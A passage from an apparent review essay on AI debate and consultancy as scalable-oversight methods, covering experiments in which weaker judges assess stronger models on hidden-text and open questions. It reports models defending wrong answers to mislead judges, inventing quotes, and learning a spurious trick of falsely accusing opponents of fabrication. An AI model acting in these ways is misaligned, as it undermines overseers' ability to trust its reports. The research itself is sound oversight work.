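| Judges | 19 students and researchers, who also debated | 21 paid annotators |
| Feedback to judges | Right answer after every session | None after initial training |
| Questions | Hard questions that all unhurried readers got right | Similar, with ambiguous questions removed and answers checked by hand |
| Sessions | 163 | 953 |

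Several of these changes could have raised the debate score without any improvement in the model. Removing ambiguous questions eliminates some that no debate could settle. Fixing the length of debates stops judges from ending them before anyone has replied, which was a common mistake among the NYU judges. Chance may also account for some of the difference, since the 2023 debate score comes from 87 debates and has a margin of error of about nine points.

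Other changes made consultancy harder for the 2024 judges. The NYU judges learned the right answer after each session and shared tips for catching GPT-4 in a lie, and they caught 87% of the consultants arguing for the wrong answer. The 2024 annotators had no such help, and consultants arguing for the wrong answer brought their accuracy down. The two studies have similar consultancy scores, but their judges made different mistakes.

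The early runs by Khan and colleagues come closer to isolating the model's effect. The first used GPT-4-32k, the same model as the NYU group, without best-of-N or rewriting. In 567 judgements on 32 questions, debate beat consultancy, and accuracy with static debates was already in the 86% to 92% range. So debate's advantage did not depend on a newer model or a search for persuasive arguments.

In the first run, the team hadn't yet imposed word limits or given consultants twice the length, so the debates probably contained more text than the consultancies. This may have inflated debate's lead. After the team equalised the lengths, debate still beat consultancy, and accuracy stayed at 86% or more.

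A small replication also suggests that debate can work without selection. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code on 40 questions with plain GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The judge scored 40% alone and 82.5% with debate. It scored 97.5% with a consultant who defended the right answer and 32.5% with one who defended the wrong answer, an average of 65%. The post gives the average as 57.5%, but its own counts don't support that. The result is in the same direction as the one from the GPT-4-32k run, though 40 questions are too few to settle much.

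These runs are evidence against the weak-models defence if it means that GPT-4 lacked the ability to debate usefully. They are consistent with a milder version, in which GPT-4 had the ability but the 2023 prompt didn't bring it out. Michael and colleagues had suspected this, and the later team's prompt tests make it more plausible. Private notes made both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 considerably more persuasive, while adding example debates to the prompt, the method used in 2023, helped Claude 2.1 very little.

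Still, neither team tried the new prompts on the NYU judges under the 2023 rules, so the prompt is only one of several possible explanations. The human results of 2023 and 2024 are not a like-for-like test of the defence. The tournament is much closer to a like-for-like test, but it covered a range of model skill in which GPT-4 was already near the top.

### Better evidence or better argument

Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer in the main test. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, that debater hadn't properly answered the opponent, and in 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence (a case could have several causes). They conclude that the debaters limit accuracy more than the judges do.

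That is the defence's central claim, and it comes from reading transcripts of the strongest debaters available to the team. But a sample of wrong verdicts will contain many failures by the debater who should have won. It leaves out debates that the judge got right because the other debater made a mistake, and a better model would make fewer of those mistakes too. The evidence for expecting a net gain has to come from the tournament, where the right answer did benefit more.

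The errors also suggest that the debaters' skill is largely in finding evidence. In the tournament, stronger debaters used more verified quotes and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often made quotes up. Of the human judges who replied to a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes. The model judge did best after only one or two rounds, and further rounds didn't help it. If debaters helped the judge mainly by refuting lies, the later rounds, where they can answer each other, should have been the valuable ones.

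All of this depends on the program that checks quotes, and on the judge using the labels it gives them. Until the researchers rewrote its instructions, the model judge ignored the labels and gave invented quotes as much weight as real ones. The paper acknowledges that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and a judge who hasn't read the real one couldn't tell. The judge would have much the same problem if a debater's knowledge came from training and there were no text to quote.

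Developers had trained these models to be helpful and truthful, which may also have made debate look more effective than it was. A model that had to defend a wrong answer sometimes conceded. A concession reveals the answer to the judge, so accuracy rises even though the debate has failed. When the researchers gave the debater with the wrong answer its own tips on deception, accuracy went up, usually because the model admitted its answer was wrong. A small change to the consultant's prompt also led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions.

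The team therefore gave both debaters the same prompt and tuned it to raise win rates, which fall when a model concedes. That should have removed most open concessions, but a model might still argue half-heartedly for something false. The consultancy results are somewhat reassuring, because the same models became quite good at misleading the judge once the team selected their most persuasive arguments. Still, Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A model with no reluctance to lie might defend wrong answers almost as well as right ones, and the judge's accuracy in these debates depends on that difference.

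## Debaters trained by self-play on hidden-text questions

Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments doesn't change the model that writes them, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train the model on the results of its debates. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at NYU trained debaters through self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The only earlier attempt to train debaters for scalable oversight, Radhakrishnan's in 2023, produced better debaters but didn't make the judge more accurate. In the NYU study, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points as the debaters became more skilled. The researchers also used baselines to separate the sources of debate's advantage over consultancy, and little of it seems to come from debaters refuting each other.

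### The debater and the judge

The debater was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that is much smaller than the leading models of 2024. The team used a version that accepts up to 262,000 tokens instead of 8,000, because some QuALITY stories are longer than 10,000 tokens.

Without further training, this model debates badly. In the paper's sample transcripts, it greets the judge as if in a school debate and never quotes the story. The team therefore first trained it to imitate better debaters, using 564 speeches that people gave in the 2023 NYU experiment and 2,010 that GPT-4-Turbo wrote at best-of-32 for Khan and colleagues. The team also included 1,716 ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model wouldn't lose that ability. This imitation-trained model is the baseline in the team's before-and-after comparisons.

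A debate has two turns. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then reads both openings and writes a second speech. The judge reads all four speeches, with each quote marked as verified or invented, and names a winner with a confidence between 50% and 100%.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, but Arnesen and colleagues found two faults in the standard version. First, it was badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence didn't match how often it was right. It was nearly always close to certain, which is a problem when its confidence serves as the reward, because a slightly better speech often earns the same score as a slightly worse one. Second, it agreed with consultants too often, 72% of the time, even before anyone had trained them to persuade it.

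The team corrected both faults by fine-tuning the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies. The model learned to predict the verdicts and confidence levels of the human judges, about 10% of whom had picked the wrong answer. The team measured the trained judge's confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name as the next word, which was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote down. The judge then stayed fixed and never trained on speeches by the Llama debaters, so any change in its accuracy comes from the speeches.

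### How a speech earns its reward

The judge gives a verdict only at the end of a debate, so the verdict alone doesn't show which speech was responsible for the result. The team dealt with this by branching each debate. One debater, the target, writes two alternative openings while its opponent writes one, which makes two versions of the first turn. In each version, the target then writes two alternative second speeches, which gives the judge four complete debates to score.

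Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's answer is 90% and 70% in the two debates that followed the first opening, and 60% and 40% in the two that followed the second. Each second speech gets the score of its own debate, and each opening gets the average of its two debates, so the first opening scores 80% and the second 50%. The tree yields three pairs of speeches to compare: the two openings, and the two second speeches after each opening. Each side takes a turn as the target, so one question gives six pairs, and 1,252 questions give 7,512.

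The team trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO takes two outputs, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. It takes no account of how much better that output is. The variant does, because the judge supplies a graded score:

L = H(P, P_θ) + α · π_θ(y_w|x)

P = σ(γ·r(y₀) − γ·r(y₁))

P_θ = σ(β·[log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

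- L is the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible.
- x is the prompt, which contains the rules, the story, the question, the assigned answer and any earlier speeches.
- y₀ and y₁ are two speeches written for the same prompt, and y_w is the one with the higher reward.
- r is a speech's reward, the judge's average confidence in the debates that contain it.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%.
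- γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. The team used 7 for debaters and 10 for consultants.
- P is the target, the strength with which the model should prefer y₀ to y₁.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, writes speech y. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, from which training starts.
- P_θ is the model's current preference, measured by how much more it has raised the probability of y₀ than that of y₁.
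- β, here 0.5, penalises the model for drifting away from the reference model.
- H is the cross-entropy, −P·log P_θ − (1 − P)·log(1 − P_θ), which is smallest when P_θ equals P.
- α, here 0.005, is the weight on a small extra term meant to make the better speech more likely. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign. Because training minimises L, the term needs a minus sign to have that effect.)

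In the example, the second speeches on the first branch scored 0.9 and 0.7. The difference of 0.2, multiplied by 7, is 1.4, so the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. With ordinary DPO, the target would be 100%. Ignoring the small extra term, the model reaches 80% when the bracket in the last formula equals 2.8, since 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. The odds that it writes the better speech rather than the worse one have then grown about 16-fold (e^2.8). If the scores had been 0.62 and 0.60, the target would have been 53.5% and the odds would have grown by only a third.

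The extra information seems to have helped. In a trial round, the version that used the judge's confidence directly won 58% and 59% of its debates against versions that used other functions of it, and those versions beat ordinary DPO 71% and 67% of the time. The full training took two rounds. After the first, the team generated new pairs with the improved model, added them to the old ones, and trained again, starting from the imitation-trained model.

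### More wins and slightly better verdicts

The team tested successive versions of the debater on 433 hard questions, after removing any that shared a story with the training transcripts. Against an average opponent from the same training run, the imitation-trained model won 31% of the time and the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model beat the imitation-trained one in 82.5% of their debates.

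When each version debated a copy of itself, the judge was four points more accurate with the final debater than with the imitation-trained one. So most of what the model learned helped it equally with right and wrong answers and cancelled out in these debates, but the rest helped more with right answers.

A gain of four percentage points on 433 questions is about 17 more correct verdicts. The paper reports a p-value below one in a million, which is too small to come from a single debate per question. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, chance alone would produce that result about once in 130,000 tries. The calculation presumably pools several debates or several versions of the debater for each question. If so, luck in individual debates probably doesn't explain the gain, but the gain might still be noticeably larger or smaller on a new set of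 questions.

The judge's accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions. To separate the two, Arnesen and colleagues let the imitation-trained model choose which answer to defend. It chose the right one 66% of the time, and they counted those questions as easy and the rest as hard. Averaged over all versions of the debater, the judge scored 82.5% on the easy questions and 65.7% on the hard ones, so it was usually right even where the model had chosen the wrong answer. The comparison slightly favors debate, since nobody had trained the model to answer questions, but it suggests that a judge can learn more from two debaters assigned to opposing answers than from a debater's own choice.

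Training the consultants, by contrast, did not change the judge's accuracy, although the judge sided with the final consultant about half the time, up from 36% with the imitation-trained one. Since accuracy did not fall with this more sceptical judge, much of the decline in the 2024 tournament was probably due to that tournament's judge.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found that judge accuracy on QuALITY rose with debater skill, without changing any model's weights. They started with 35 prompts describing debating strategies, grouped into seven families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, the strategies competed in debates, the weaker half dropped out, and a model wrote variations on the survivors. In one run, the correlation between a strategy's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy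 on new questions was 0.892, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the run used only ten questions and the team kept one of the seven families bad on purpose, so the correlation partly reflects the gap between those strategies and the ones meant to win.

Their control condition is more informative. They kept the debates the same but rewarded the two debaters jointly whenever the judge picked the right answer, which requires an answer key. On new questions, strategies selected for winning did as well as or better than strategies selected for this joint reward, and their accuracy fell less between old and new questions. The question sets had between 3 and 100 questions, so this is suggestive at most. If the result holds up, rewarding persuasion when there is no answer key would sacrifice little accuracy.

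### Where debate's advantage comes from

Debate could outperform ordinary consultancy because the judge hears two sides instead of one, or because those sides can respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these two explanations with two new baselines. They call ordinary consultancy "single consultancy" to distinguish it from the new baselines.

In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge scores the two transcripts separately, and the researchers average the scores. Suppose the right answer is B. The judge is 70% sure of A after hearing the consultant for A, and 85% sure of B after hearing the consultant for B. Single consultancy would score 50%, with one wrong verdict and one right one. The ensemble gives A an average of (70% + 15%)/2 = 42.5%, so the verdict is B. Averaging gives the right verdict even when the judge believes whichever consultant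 it hears, as long as it believes the honest one a little more.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in a single transcript, so it can compare the two cases directly before giving one verdict. The transcript resembles a debate, except that neither consultant has seen the other's speeches. All three kinds of consultancy use the same model, which was trained to win single consultancies.

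| Format | Judge accuracy | Gain | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 4 points | A case for each answer, scored separately |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 3 points | Both cases side by side |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points | Debaters read each other's openings, and trained against an opponent |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's arguments, recovers seven of them. Most of the previously reported advantage of debate over consultancy could therefore come from hearing two sides, at least in this setup. Hearing two sides is part of debate, but the argument in the 2018 proposal depends on a liar losing because the opponent exposes the lie.

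The last two points combine two changes, since the debaters could respond to each other and had trained in a different game. To separate these, the team trained further models for debates with only one turn, where nobody can respond and a debate looks exactly like a double consultancy to the judge. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultant. Training against an opponent therefore made the speeches more informative even without rebuttals.

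The table also averages over every version of each model, including those from early in training, when debaters and consultants were more alike, so it may understate how much training against an opponent can add. Debate leads double consultancy by only 0.3 points on easy questions but by 3.7 points on hard ones (65.7% against 62.0%). If that difference is real, the adversarial part of debate is most useful on hard questions, where judges most need help.

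### What the debaters learned

The clearest change was in the use of evidence. The final debater quoted 96% more words than the imitation-trained model. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this drop varied so much that it was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

A likely reason is that the judge sees a debater's speech next to a rival's. An assertion without evidence looks weak beside a quotation, so the debater has to find quotations too. A consultant has no rival and can do well by repeating whatever the judge already finds convincing. Repetition works equally well for true and false answers, which would explain why better consultants did not change the judge's accuracy.

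A test with a second judge supports this reading. The team had GPT-4o, with no training for the task, judge the same debaters and consultants. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. So the debaters' new skills persuaded both judges, while the consultants had partly adapted to the peculiarities of the judge they trained against. The evidence would be stronger with human judges or a model from another developer, since OpenAI made both judges and they may share some biases.

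One sample debate is about a story in which a broken lift delays a man on his way to propose. The question is whether he wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The imitation-trained model argued for the first answer by quoting one line of his rehearsed speech, "Will you be provisionally mine?", and then repeated its conclusion until it ran out of space. The fully trained model quoted the whole passage, in which he also calls his love temporary. A judge who has never seen the story learns much more from the longer quotation.

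But the same transcript shows that quoted words are a crude measure. The other debater padded the end of both its speeches with an irrelevant passage about the man kicking the lift door. Some of the 96% is probably similar padding.

### No sign that rebuttal mattered

The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, in which the debaters couldn't respond to each other, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters may not have really been refuting each other, or that the judge may have gained nothing from the refutations.

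The lift debate points to the first. In its opening speech, the debater for the temporary arrangement labels two quotes as its opponent's inventions before it has read anything the opponent wrote. In its second speech, it accuses the opponent of using a quote that isn't in the story, then presents the same sentence as the real wording. The judge could see from the markings that the quotes were genuine. This looks like a trick that training happened to reward, and *Research Update RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy* describes similar spurious criticism in models trained on mathematics problems.

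An eight-billion-parameter debater may be too weak to find the flaw in an opponent's case. If so, the weak-models defence would still hold, but as a claim about refutation. Later evidence is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference with much stronger debaters, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal helped when the judge was weak.

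### Training and the 2023 null result

The study supports the claim that early debaters needed training, because accuracy rose as the debater improved while the judge and the questions stayed the same.

A lack of rebuttals now seems a less likely explanation for why judge accuracy didn't improve in 2023, because accuracy rose with debater skill even in the NYU team's one-turn debates. The amount of quoted evidence is a better candidate. Radhakrishnan noted that it stayed roughly constant during training, whereas at NYU it nearly doubled. If a judge in the hidden-text setup learns mainly from quotations, training that doesn't produce more or better quotations should leave its accuracy unchanged.

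The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. Radhakrishnan began with Claude 2, a far more capable model than Llama-3-8B, and used a different training method and a different judge. The NYU debater had more room to improve because it started low. Its four-point gain is also measured from a model that had already learned to imitate people and GPT-4-Turbo, so it shows the effect of self-play alone. Training as a whole, starting from a model that didn't quote at all, may well have produced a larger gain.

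Even so, a four-point gain is small. Radhakrishnan had gained slightly more, 4.6 points, by training the judge alongside the debater. The NYU result also can't show whether debate beats a judge working alone, because all of the study's baselines are forms of consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger models might discover ways to confuse the judge, for instance with arguments so long and tangled that an honest opponent can't point to the error.

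In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael also pointed out that so far the supervisor has become more accurate, while the eventual aim is to train models that are themselves more accurate and reliably truthful. The NYU design couldn't test for that because it assigned the model an answer to defend and trained it to argue as persuasively as it could, whether the answer was right or wrong.

The debaters were also much less capable than their judge. Llama-3-8B had more information than GPT-4-Turbo about each question only because it could read the story, and training led it to pass on more of what it read. This helps a judge that lacks the text, but it may be of little use to one that has all the relevant information and can't follow the reasoning.

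## Weak model judges on tasks with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge debates by a stronger one, both with and without a text hidden from the judges. Debate beat consultancy in both setups. But when nothing was hidden, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and stronger debaters barely helped. A smaller experiment that year did find a clear gain on questions with nothing hidden, after the researchers trained the judge.

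### Nine tasks and four judges

The DeepMind team turned existing question sets into nine tasks with two answer options per question, and drew 128 questions from each.

| Type of task | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can read |
| Nothing hidden | GPQA without the explanation; MMLU (school and college subjects); TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods); PrOntoQA (logic); GSM8KQA (school mathematics) |
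| Images, nothing hidden | MMMU (college-level questions about pictures) |

In some of these tasks, each option is a complete solution, so a judge that can follow the steps needs no help. A PrOntoQA option is a chain of reasoning from invented premises, and the team made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" in the right one. A GSM8KQA option is a short computer program, and only one of the two programs computes the right number.

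Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, did all the arguing in the main experiments. Debates had three rounds, and in each round it wrote four versions of an argument and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged best, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro about equally well, and Gemma 7B worst. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so on the image task the judge was as capable as the debaters.

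### Debate against the judge alone

This is how each judge did with debate, compared with answering the same questions alone:

| Judge | Hidden text | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse on text; no significant difference on images (p = 0.11) |

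The null result is that debate didn't reliably beat the judge's own unaided answers on tasks with nothing hidden. On the text tasks, debate did beat assigned consultancy, whether or not an article was hidden from the judge. Its lead over consultancy is less certain on the image task, because the paper's main text says consultancy was significantly worse but an appendix lists that task as an exception.

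Debate did not make up for hiding the article from the judges. All four, including Gemma 7B, did best when they could read it themselves.

The one significant gain with nothing hidden, for GPT-3.5, isn't strong evidence. The team made five such comparisons, and the chance of at least one reaching p = 0.037 by luck could be nearly one in five. But the study could also easily have missed a small benefit. The five text tasks with nothing hidden have 640 questions in total, so a judge that scored 75% would have a margin of error of about three points.

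Kenton and colleagues give little weight to two of the judges. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, so we can learn little from its results about supervising a stronger model. They therefore rely on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and conclude that the benefit was small or absent. That's sensible, but if researchers can discount a judge for being either too weak or too strong, they can explain away almost any null result. A fair test would set the capability gap between judge and debaters in advance.

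Khan and colleagues had run into the same problem before they settled on hidden stories. They had copies of GPT-4 debate each other on ten public benchmarks, with GPT-4 also as the judge. On all of them except TruthfulQA, debate did worse than the best single-model method, such as asking GPT-4 to reason step by step. GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all ten, so the team also tried GPQA, where it scored below 40%, but the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case.

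They also tried a weaker judge. Claude 2 read debates between copies of GPT-4 and did no better on sets such as MMLU than it did alone. (Kenton and colleagues describe these earlier tests as using only judges equal to the debaters, which overlooks the one with Claude 2.)

Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, thinks the transcripts mostly added noise to decisions that GPT-4 was already getting right. Where GPT-4 did badly alone, it also couldn't argue well. Valentine doesn't consider these failures strong evidence against debate, because the team spent only a few weeks on the experiments and didn't train any models. Still, such questions should have favoured debate in one way, because models defending wrong answers concede more often when they have no long story to quote selectively.

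### When the model chooses its own answer

Debate's lead over consultancy depends partly on assigning the consultant's answer at random. Fabien Roger objected to this baseline in *Open consultancy*. If the aim is to get correct answers from an untrusted expert, one can let the expert choose its side instead of assigning one at random, and train it to be as convincing as possible.

Suppose c_c is how convincing the expert can make the correct answer to the judge, and c_i is how convincing it can make the incorrect one. An expert trained only to convince the judge will choose the correct answer whenever c_c is greater than c_i. After training, Roger would accept the expert's choice without using the judge.

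Roger argues that training an expert on the judge's scores can even outperform debate when the judge is erratic. In an invented example, the judge gives true arguments an average score of 52% and false ones 48%, but individual scores can be tens of points higher or lower. A debate compares one erratic score with another, so the right answer wins only slightly more than half the time. An expert trained on thousands of scores learns that true arguments score four points higher on average, so it argues for the truth every time.

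A commenter who works on scalable oversight disputed the example's assumption that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge sees the opposing one. A model could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, and a judge who saw only that proof might accept it. The judge would find it easier to reject next to a proof of the opposite. If false arguments are as convincing as true ones until somebody answers them, an expert that chooses its own side has no incentive to choose the true one.

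A researcher who had used the coin-flip baseline also defended it in the comments. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, without supervising anything. Starting both methods at 50% makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from each. The researcher agreed that open consultancy was a good idea, but said the fair comparison was with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

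Kenton and colleagues made that comparison with transcripts they already had. For open consultancy, they kept only those in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending that answer the protagonist. Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answers were correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions.

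Debate's advantage in overall accuracy then disappeared. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. With nothing hidden, the best judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. Roger had given a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY. These results are in the direction Roger expected, but they don't test the prediction, because it was about consultants trained by reinforcement learning.

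But the judges made different mistakes under the two methods. In open consultancy, they were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the protagonist's wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its right ones.

The totals can still be similar, as some invented figures show. Suppose the model chooses correctly 84% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of a consultant's answers whether they are right or wrong. The judge scores 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.05, or about 81%. With debate, suppose the judge accepts 85% of the protagonist's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The judge scores 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.50, or about 79%. The consultancy judge scores slightly higher but rejects only 5% of wrong answers, compared with 50% for the debate judge.

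The second judge is more useful for training. If the verdict is the reward, the consultancy judge in this example rewards right and wrong answers equally often, so the model learns nothing about which are right, and training may reinforce its mistakes. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* goes further. It argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment and proposes one based on the difference in agents' scores.

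Better detection of wrong answers is the most encouraging result in the DeepMind study, but the study doesn't compare it with the judge working alone. When nothing is hidden, the judge can answer each question by itself. Without help, it might also have avoided some of the errors it caught in debate, and an unopposed consultant may have led it away from the right answer.

### The effect of stronger debaters

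If weak debaters caused the null result, better debaters should raise accuracy on the same tasks. Kenton and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one test, best-of-four selection raised the debater's Elo rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. The selection may have been too mild, or it may have favored arguments that didn't suit the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the selecting, even when another model was the judge. In the QuALITY tournament, Khan and colleagues had found that extra selection raised accuracy less when the selecting model was different from the judge.

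In the other test, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro (with and without selection) debated one another, giving one speech each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged. Stronger debaters made the judge modestly more accurate, mainly on the hidden-text tasks. On tasks with nothing hidden, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much.

Debaters were still more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, and this advantage was especially clear when nothing was hidden. But the advantage didn't clearly grow as debaters got stronger, and accuracy rises only if it grows. The team suggests that the judge relies less on the debaters' arguments when it can work through the question on its own.

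This is weaker evidence against the weak-models defence than it seems, because none of the five debaters was more capable than the judge. A model is unlikely to learn much about mathematics from a debate between weaker models. The team got somewhat similar results when they repeated the test with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, but only the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro were clearly stronger than that judge. Testing whether debater strength matters when nothing is hidden would require several debaters of different ability, all better than the judge.

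### Mistakes by the judge

The transcripts are clearer evidence that the judge was the problem. The team read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| Judge was inattentive | 0 | 2 |
| Debater with the right answer argued badly | 1 | 2 |
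| Question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| Judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

The judge was at fault in 14 cases and the debater in three. On PrOntoQA, the losing debater had often identified the exact flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge didn't use it. When Khan and colleagues tested human judges who couldn't read the story, most mistakes came instead from the debater's poor choice of quotes. The sample of errors here is small and covers only two tasks, but a better debater could have done little about most of them.

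Changing the judges' instructions didn't fix the problem. Showing the judges up to six example debates made no significant difference. Asking them to reason in writing before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one also made no significant difference, so the judges apparently gained little from the rebuttals.

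### Training the judge on debates

In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), Charlie George and colleagues got a different result by training the judge. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option to be debated against the right one. They trained the judges on 500 debate transcripts labelled with the correct answers. As in Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment, the baseline was a "blind" judge trained on the same questions and answers without the debates.

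The test covered 1,000 questions, and judges read each debate twice with the order of the debaters reversed.

| Debaters | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind judge) | 69.20% | 73.00% |
| Copies of the judge's original model | 69.75% | 77.65% |
| GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| GPT-4o, best of four arguments | 75.20% | 79.75% |

Debates between copies of GPT-4o with best-of-four selection raised judge accuracy by six points for GPT-3.5 and by nearly seven for GPT-4o mini. With 1,000 questions, gains of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between using a single draft and selecting the best of four is too small to distinguish from chance.

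With GPT-3.5 as judge, nearly all of the gain required debaters stronger than the judge, as the weak-models defence would predict. With GPT-4o mini as judge, debates between copies of the same model produced more than two thirds of the gain. When GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself, its score rose from 79.80% to 82.85%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Training the judge seems to have been essential. Without it, GPT-3.5 never reached the blind judge's 69.20%, whichever model debated. The team found, as others had, that prompting alone didn't help on questions with nothing hidden. Debate also didn't help when the judge was trained on debates by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, presumably because the judge had learned to ignore the arguments.

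The trained GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate with debaters that had higher Elo ratings, but Julian Michael questioned this trend in the comments. The judge had trained on debates by GPT-4o, so debates by weaker models were less familiar to it, which alone could have lowered its accuracy. George replied that the ratings stayed roughly the same with an untrained judge, and that training a separate judge for each debater would give much the same graph. This answers part of the objection. Michael would also have found the trend more convincing if best-of-four selection had significantly raised the debater's rating, but it didn't.

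The gain may also have come from GPT-4o arguing a little less firmly for answers it would reject. A judge trained on 500 labelled debates could learn to detect this difference and pick the answer GPT-4o would choose. Its accuracy should then level off near GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o mini's best score as a judge was 79.75%, and a slightly later version of GPT-4o scored 79.80% when answering alone. The match may be a coincidence, but the experiment can't rule out that the judge relied on how firmly GPT-4o argued. A debater trained to win would no longer argue less firmly for the answers it would reject.

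### Reasons for remaining optimistic

Kenton and colleagues call their results weakly promising. They write that strong evidence for debate would be the judge clearly doing better with debate than alone, or doing as well with debate as when it reads the article. They found neither, but they give two main reasons for optimism.

One possible reason is that nobody had trained the debaters to debate. Testing this would require training models on the judge's verdicts on these same tasks. The results would support the explanation only if the judge became more accurate and the debaters got better at answering the questions. Members of the group later ran training experiments of this kind. Their 2024 results give only modest grounds for expecting success, because neither best-of-four selection nor extra rounds had helped. The team describes both findings as mildly negative. Trained debaters might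 still learn to use the extra rounds to attack each other's claims.

The other reason is that developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so models get little training in judging debates. To support this explanation, a judge trained on debates would have to beat one trained equally hard on the questions alone. This happened in the MMLU-Pro experiment, for two judges and one set of questions. On hidden stories, Khan and colleagues had also improved GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge by training it on correct verdicts from human debates, although training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse. These experiments did not test whether a trained judge stays accurate against debaters that are also being trained to beat it. They also did not test trained judges on subjects that have no answer key to train them with, which are the subjects debate is meant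 for.

The DeepMind team also wanted to repeat the study with human judges, and with debaters that hadn't had training in honesty.

Valentine said he would think less of debate if it didn't help GPT-4 on tasks where the next generation of models was far better than GPT-4. In this test, GPT-4 would judge debates between those models, with nothing hidden, and its results would be compared with how it did alone.

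## Newer models debating without further training

By 2026, researchers could test debate with far more capable models than in 2024, still without training them to debate. In the main study, which hid nothing from the judge, debate helped the three most capable pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the early null results were due to weak models. But the researchers had changed the rules as well as the models, and their critic could agree with the answer it was reviewing.

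### A critic that can agree

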